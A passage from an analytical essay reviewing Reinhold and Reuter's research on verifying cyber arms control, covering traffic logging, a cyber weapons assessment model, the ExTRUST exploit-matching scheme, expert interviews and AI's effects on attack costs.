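| 20 years | 94% | 69% |

Even after ten years, between a quarter and more than half of the zero-days would still be secret. The columns differ because Ablon and Bogart calculated the two figures in different ways, and the second is a median of yearly shares that varied widely. The first column is probably too optimistic, because the 6.9-year estimate leaves out flaws that programmers unknowingly removed when they rewrote the code. Nobody announces such a flaw, so inspectors might never learn what to search for.

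Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on the US policy of keeping or disclosing flaws, cautions that the dataset is small and possibly unusual. It adds that the study measured public disclosure, while critics of secrecy worry more about rivals secretly finding the same flaw. Public disclosure is the right measure for verification, because inspectors need the published details. The age of the data is a bigger concern, because AI may now speed up the search for flaws, as delegates at the UN feared in July 2026. If it does, zero-days may become public sooner and the records would not have to last as long.

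To search for an exploit's pattern later, the inspectors would also need the stored content of the traffic, because the pattern is in the content and not the metadata. A connection that carries one gigabit per second on average produces about 10.8 terabytes a day, or 39 petabytes in ten years. Metadata for 1,000 connections a second, at 100 bytes each, would come to about 32 terabytes over the same period, which fits on a few hard disks. A rich state could pay to store 39 petabytes, but a defence ministry seems much less likely to agree to keep ten years of its own communications for foreign inspectors to search.

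### What a government would have to reveal

The central difficulty of the proposal is that governments could accept measurements of size because they reveal so little, but for the same reason these measurements cannot separate lawful from forbidden use. A ministry may use 50 kilowatts for payroll, defence or attacks on a neighbour. Traffic records can sometimes show which, but they would also show a rival which agencies communicate, when their staff work and which of their systems have unrepaired flaws. Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that such records may contain secrets, and hope to balance verification against privacy and sovereignty by anonymising them. Shortening the addresses would protect individual officials much better than it would protect the state, because the ministry's network would remain identifiable.

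People outside government would be exposed too if inspectors monitored the large exchange points where networks meet. Saalbach's chapter in the 2019 textbook cites statistical modelling from the US Naval Research Laboratory in which an adversary who controlled such a point could unmask a Tor user within weeks, sometimes days. Inspectors with that access could identify dissidents as well as soldiers. Monitoring only the edges of declared military networks would be safer, but it would miss everything the state did elsewhere.

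*An Introduction to Cyber Peacekeeping* (2017) proposes that peacekeepers monitoring a cease-fire record a baseline of normal network traffic and then look for deviations, which is easier than judging every connection. However, an operation already under way when they start would become part of the baseline. The parties could also declare the attacks they had used and the systems they had entered, but each would risk losing an advantage if the peacekeepers then fixed the flaws that made those attacks possible.

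Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that agreements on AI development, a neighbouring field, need inspection methods that protect privacy. Size is more informative for AI than for cyber weapons, because the AI development Baker has in mind relies on thousands of specialised chips, whereas developing an exploit may take only one laptop. Baker also recommends starting with an incomplete verification system whose gaps the parties could close quickly once they had the political will.

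Something similar might work for computer networks. States could begin by exchanging power and bandwidth readings from declared facilities. A sudden jump would entitle the other states to an explanation and, if it did not satisfy them, to metadata for a particular week. Experts acceptable to both sides would examine content only after a serious incident. Reinhold and Reuter allow for such steps when they say that monitoring could intensify if verification required it. The early stages would be closer to confidence-building than to the INF inspections, since no single reading would prove a breach.

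No one knows how well any of this would work. Reinhold and Reuter report no trial, and they leave open how effective the measurements are, how thresholds should adjust to new technology and how to prevent evasion. Reinhold later addressed technical measures for de-escalating cyber conflicts between states and controlling cyber weapons in his doctoral dissertation, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023). A university could run a small trial without a treaty. It could stage attacks from its own network in some weeks and not in others, give outside observers only the meter readings and metadata, and check whether they could identify the weeks with attacks.

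## How the argument was revised, tested and received, 2020 to 2026

The two textbook chapters left three practical questions open: what counts as a cyber weapon, how states could reduce stocks of exploits they are afraid to show one another, and what use a tamper-evident log would be in a crisis. Reinhold and Reuter worked on all three, and Reinhold collected the results in his 2023 dissertation, which reprints twelve publications, including both textbook chapters. In it, he says that he wrote every section of the verification chapter and that Reuter helped refine its argument and structure. He lists eight of the twelve publications as peer-reviewed, including all the new work on the three questions but neither textbook chapter.

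### Recognising a weapon before anyone uses it

In a 2021 paper, *Towards a Cyber Weapons Assessment Model*, Reinhold and Reuter proposed identifying cyber weapons by examining the software itself. A treaty that limits such weapons needs a test that works before they are used, which definitions based on intent or damage cannot provide.

An examiner assesses 16 technical properties, including whether the developers tailored the code to one particular target, whether they tested it in a dedicated facility, and whether an operator can steer it or stop it from spreading. The examiner answers yes, no, partially or unknown for each. These answers feed into seven indicators: how the software spreads, how independently it acts, how far humans can control it, what supporting infrastructure it needs, how good its methods of entry are, what its payload does and what unintended effects it may have. The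 model gives no overall score, and governments would still have to decide where the threshold lies.

Reinhold and Reuter designed it for bodies such as Germany's export control office, which can demand documentation and code from a company that wants a licence. It therefore works much better for controlling trade than for controlling arsenals. An army that writes its own exploits doesn't apply for a licence, so an inspector would have to find the exploits before assessing them.

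They tried the model on three known programs. Stuxnet contained details of the Iranian plant's equipment and two methods of attack, one changing the speed of the centrifuges and the other raising the pressure in them. TRISIS, also called TRITON, attacked the system that reacts to dangerous faults in a Saudi petrochemical plant, where it was discovered in 2017. Emotet spread through infected emails from 2014 onwards, and its operators sold access to the computers it had infected. The model classed the first two as cyber weapons and Emotet as something closer to "digital vandalism".

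Reinhold and Reuter say that these cases are an illustration and that a proper validation would need systematic testing. They also chose the cases with the expected answers in mind, and drew the technical details from analysts' reports written after the attacks. Even with these details, some ratings are unclear. The results describe Stuxnet as having no dedicated "kill switch" in one place and a faulty one in another.

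A more serious problem is that Reinhold and Reuter decided Emotet was not a cyber weapon using criteria that their definition doesn't contain. For the final decision, they adapted a definition from the Tallinn Manual, a study of international law by independent experts. Their version counts software as a cyber weapon if it has the technical capability to injure or kill people or to damage objects. They accept that Emotet could cause damage, and mention a reported infection that made hardware overheat, but they excluded it because it had no selected target and nobody steered it. The choice of a target is also close to the attacker's intention, which the model was supposed to leave out.

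By the same reasoning, they think NotPetya was probably not a cyber weapon, although it used the leaked EternalBlue exploit and did great commercial damage. A treaty based on the model could thus restrict a carefully aimed program but not a reckless one, which fits badly with the aim of limiting destruction in war. The list of 16 properties is useful for describing software in common terms, but the distinction between weapons and other software needs more work.

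### Comparing secret stockpiles

Declaring exploits to a rival would let the rival repair the flaws. Reinhold and Reuter, with the computer scientists Philipp Kühn, Daniel Günther and Thomas Schneider, designed a system called ExTRUST to get around this. It shows states which flaws they have in common and keeps the others secret. Suppose that two states each hold three:

| State | Flaws it enters | What it learns |
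|---|---|---|
| A | mail server, router, phone | B also holds the router flaw |
| B | router, web browser, factory controller | A also holds the router flaw |

Neither state learns about the other's remaining flaws (A's in the mail server and the phone, B's in the browser and the factory controller). But A now knows that B could use the router flaw against A's networks, so keeping the flaw secret has become less attractive. If the two states report it to the manufacturer, each stock falls from three flaws to two.

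The states first describe every flaw in a standard form that a computer can read. The descriptions must be detailed enough to tell different flaws apart, but not so detailed that two states might describe the same flaw differently and miss the match.

The comparison must also be secret. If the states exchanged fingerprints of their descriptions, a rival could calculate the fingerprints of many likely flaws and look for matches. The team first built a prototype with a blockchain and then turned to multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs. No neutral authority has to run the system, and states can join or leave at any time.

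The team analysed the design on paper, then implemented and tested it. They found that it is too slow for real-time results but fast enough for arms control, and that it withstands guessing attacks and dishonest participants. These results support the cryptography, but they cannot show whether a government would enter its real flaws.

A state has some reason to be honest, because it can discover a match only for a flaw it has entered. It can still hold back its best exploits, and a match doesn't oblige it to tell the manufacturer. It could quietly repair its own routers and keep using the flaw against a third country.

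ExTRUST might also find few matches. If two governments' stocks overlapped by only 5.7%, the share of flaws that Ablon and Bogart estimated outsiders discover within a year, a state with 100 flaws would find about six matches. The real figure could be higher, since intelligence agencies probably search the same popular products, but the flaws that only one state knows would remain. ExTRUST also cannot verify a cap of 100 exploits, because nobody sees the total, so it is better understood as a way to remove some flaws without any cap.

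### Showing that a state took no part in an attack

In 2023, Reinhold and Reuter published a second design in a German journal of peace research. It includes a new use for the logs described in the verification chapter, which a wrongly accused state can use to try to show that it did not carry out an attack.

Reinhold and Reuter give the example of the December 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies, which cut off electricity to up to 230,000 people for one to six hours. Suspicion fell on Russia immediately because the attackers' internet addresses were there. Reinhold and Reuter point out that this alone was not enough evidence, since someone else could have laid a false trail. A government that fears a second attack may have little time to investigate before it responds.

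Their scheme involves an attacked state B, a suspect A and a neutral country D:

1. B traces the attack to a computer in D but cannot follow the trail further in time. Because of existing tensions, it suspects A.
2. A hands over its log of connections between its military and intelligence networks and the outside world.
3. B compares this log with its own records and, if D cooperates, with D's.
4. If no connection from A's networks matches the attack in time and size, B has less reason to retaliate against A.

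A would record only metadata, at the gateways where data leave its networks, and could shorten the addresses as the verification chapter had suggested.

The records could cover a much shorter period than a search for old zero-days requires. Reinhold and Reuter cite Mandiant's estimates that attacks in 2016 lasted an average of 146 days before detection, and up to 469 days in Europe and the Middle East. By 2019 the worldwide average had fallen to 56 days. At the earlier rate of 1,000 connections a second, 469 days of metadata would take up about 4 terabytes. Storage is therefore a minor obstacle, although a state accused of an unusually long operation would need older records.

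The paper is more cautious about tampering than the verification chapter, which claimed that chained logs prevent any alteration. Reinhold and Reuter now accept that a state in control of its own log can always cheat, for example by leaving out a gateway or certain addresses. They rely on self-interest to discourage this. If state B's records contain a connection missing from state A's log, A loses credibility and its log will not help it in the next crisis.

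That incentive is reasonable but works only if somebody discovers the omission. A could also act through "patriotic hackers" outside its official networks, and Reinhold and Reuter see no technical remedy for this. Even an honest log might not help an innocent state. If A's ministry regularly exchanged data with the same hosting company in D that the attackers had used, the shortened addresses could make harmless traffic look suspicious. And a log that clears A of attacking B might expose A's spying on somebody else. Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that this could put governments off.

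Unlike ExTRUST, this design exists only as a concept, and Reinhold lists simulations of different networks as future work. It may be most useful between governments that want to avoid a war and need something to show their own hardliners.

Reinhold presents the dissertation's results as evidence against Burgers and Robinson's view that the technology is an obstacle to cyber arms control. The work shows that computer scientists can build tools for this purpose. But Burgers and Robinson's stronger objection, that states can cheat with little risk of exposure, still largely holds for both designs.

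### What ten experts thought

In 2023, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter reported in *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* what specialists saw as the main obstacles. The study is also part of Reinhold's dissertation. In December 2021 and January 2022, the team interviewed ten experts from Germany, the United States and Switzerland, including researchers and people involved in policy. They anonymised the transcripts. To sort the answers, they took 13 headings from the existing literature and added six along the way, but dropped three that proved too broad, leaving 16.

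More than half of the experts named the lack of a definition of cyber weapons as an obstacle, and some rejected the term. The experts gave the lack of political will more weight than it had in the literature. Several said that governments are still finding out what cyber tools can do for them and do not want to give up an advantage that a rival might keep. Dual use and verification were the other main difficulties.

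The study's conclusion on verification is much more pessimistic than the textbook chapter's. The experts saw no chance for it, mainly because effective checks would have to be very intrusive. One contrasted chemical weapons programmes, which need large facilities, with a cyber programme that "could literally be one laptop". The experts were mostly political scientists, and Reinhold suggests in his dissertation, which includes both this study and the verification chapter, that some may have misjudged what is feasible because they lacked detailed technical knowledge.

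His explanation may be partly right, but the interviews can't settle it. The published interview guide, a shortened version, includes questions about whether lists of banned items, independent inspections and other methods from the Chemical Weapons Convention would work for cyber weapons. It does not mention power meters, bandwidth or connection logs, so the experts may have rejected inspections on the chemical model without considering the 2019 proposals. Besides their technical doubts, they also thought states would refuse checks that exposed their defences, a problem that better measuring equipment would not solve.

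Another weakness of the guide is a question about the "unsolvable problems" that make cyber arms control impossible, which may have encouraged gloomy answers. The first half of the printed version also concerns human control of autonomous weapons, a subject the accompanying note does not explain. Reinhold and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked the coding independently, that all the experts came from the Global North, and that some had written the literature the team compared their answers with. The interviews also took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ten such interviews are good evidence of what objections a proposal will meet, but they do little to show that those objections are correct.

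The study recommends banning certain acts instead of controlling tools. One expert called for "behavioral regulation, not technology regulation", and another thought states might realistically agree on which targets are acceptable. The precedent is the "general purpose criterion" of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a chemical counts as a weapon because of its intended purpose. The interviewers asked about this criterion directly, so the idea did not come entirely from the experts.

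Such a ban would not require counting exploits, and it would still apply as technology changed. But if a hospital's computers fail, somebody still has to show that a state attacked them and which state it was. One expert said the general purpose criterion would be useless without a way to find the perpetrators. Another said that verification would require a globally recognised mechanism for attribution. The study concludes that a ban needs an independent and credible attribution mechanism.

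The experts are therefore less opposed to verification than they first appear. They gave up on inspecting tools in advance and moved the checking to after an attack. This has become more realistic because states and companies now regularly attribute attacks, although Reinhold and colleagues may be too optimistic in calling the results often reliable. An accusation by the victim's own government is unlikely to convince the accused state's allies. The INF inspections also reassured governments before any weapon was fired, which even perfect attribution could not do. A ban on acts can deter and punish attacks, but it would do little to reassure a government that fears a surprise attack.

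### What changed in the 2024 edition

Little of this work appears in the second edition of the arms control chapter. Reinhold and Reuter added a sentence recommending the 2021 model as an effective way to assess software before use, but did not mention the model's three test cases or the trouble with Emotet. The chapter's reference list omits the interview study and the two 2023 designs, so students who read only this chapter still get mainly the 2019 argument.

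The revision did correct one overstatement by limiting the phrase "one-shot weapons" to zero-days. This matters for arms control because tools that still work after their first use are worth stockpiling, and states have more reason to fear one another's stocks.

Another change is harder to defend. In 2019, Reinhold and Reuter described a constant fear that military cyber attacks could shut down critical infrastructure, but added that no empirical studies suggested such incidents were likely. The 2024 edition repeats the fear without that qualification. By then, the Ukrainian blackout had shown that such attacks were possible. But in a 2023 study of Russia's war against Ukraine, Reinhold and Reuter themselves found that cyber operations had not played a decisive role, and that Russia relied on conventional force even when it attacked infrastructure. Adding that finding would have been more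 useful than deleting the qualification.

The updated history also makes the treaties that the chapter uses as models look less secure. In 2019 the INF Treaty was close to collapse, but New START, the remaining US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, was still in operation. The 2024 edition reports that the INF Treaty has ended and that inspections under New START have stopped, after Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Russia also left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe that year. None of this happened because missiles or tanks couldn't be counted, which supports the interviewees' view that political will matters more than the literature had suggested.

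### AI and the cost of an attack

Reinhold and Reuter turned to AI in a 2022 book chapter, *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*. They regard AI and cyber weapons as closely related, since both consist of code and programmers can build artificial networks in which to train and test them. AI also suits cyber forces' need to process more and more information in less and less time.

They see mostly difficulties for arms control. People may be unable to follow how an AI system reached a decision, or to check the decision before the system acts. An automated defence could blame the wrong state because it was poorly trained or because an attacker had planted false clues. An attacker who knew the system could build a copy and practise deceiving it. This would worsen the problem of wrongful accusation, and a log of past connections would be little use if the response came within seconds.

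The chapter also considers how AI could support arms control. Reinhold and Reuter emphasise AI's ability to find patterns in large amounts of data, which would help inspectors compare months of connection records from several countries. A human analyst could then examine the few suspicious matches. This use is safer than automated defence because an inspector has time to question the result.

AI may also undermine their assumption that most attacks rely on known flaws. If AI makes new flaws easy to find, attackers will have less reason to rely on old ones.

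Cheaper attacks would also weaken two of Reinhold and Reuter's proposals. The 2021 model treats code tailored to one target as a sign of a weapon, but criminals could afford such code too. Measuring a facility's staff and electricity use would reveal less, because a small unit could rent computing power elsewhere. The company renting it out would have records, however. Several of the interviewed experts wanted private firms to take part in verification, and AI providers would now be obvious candidates.
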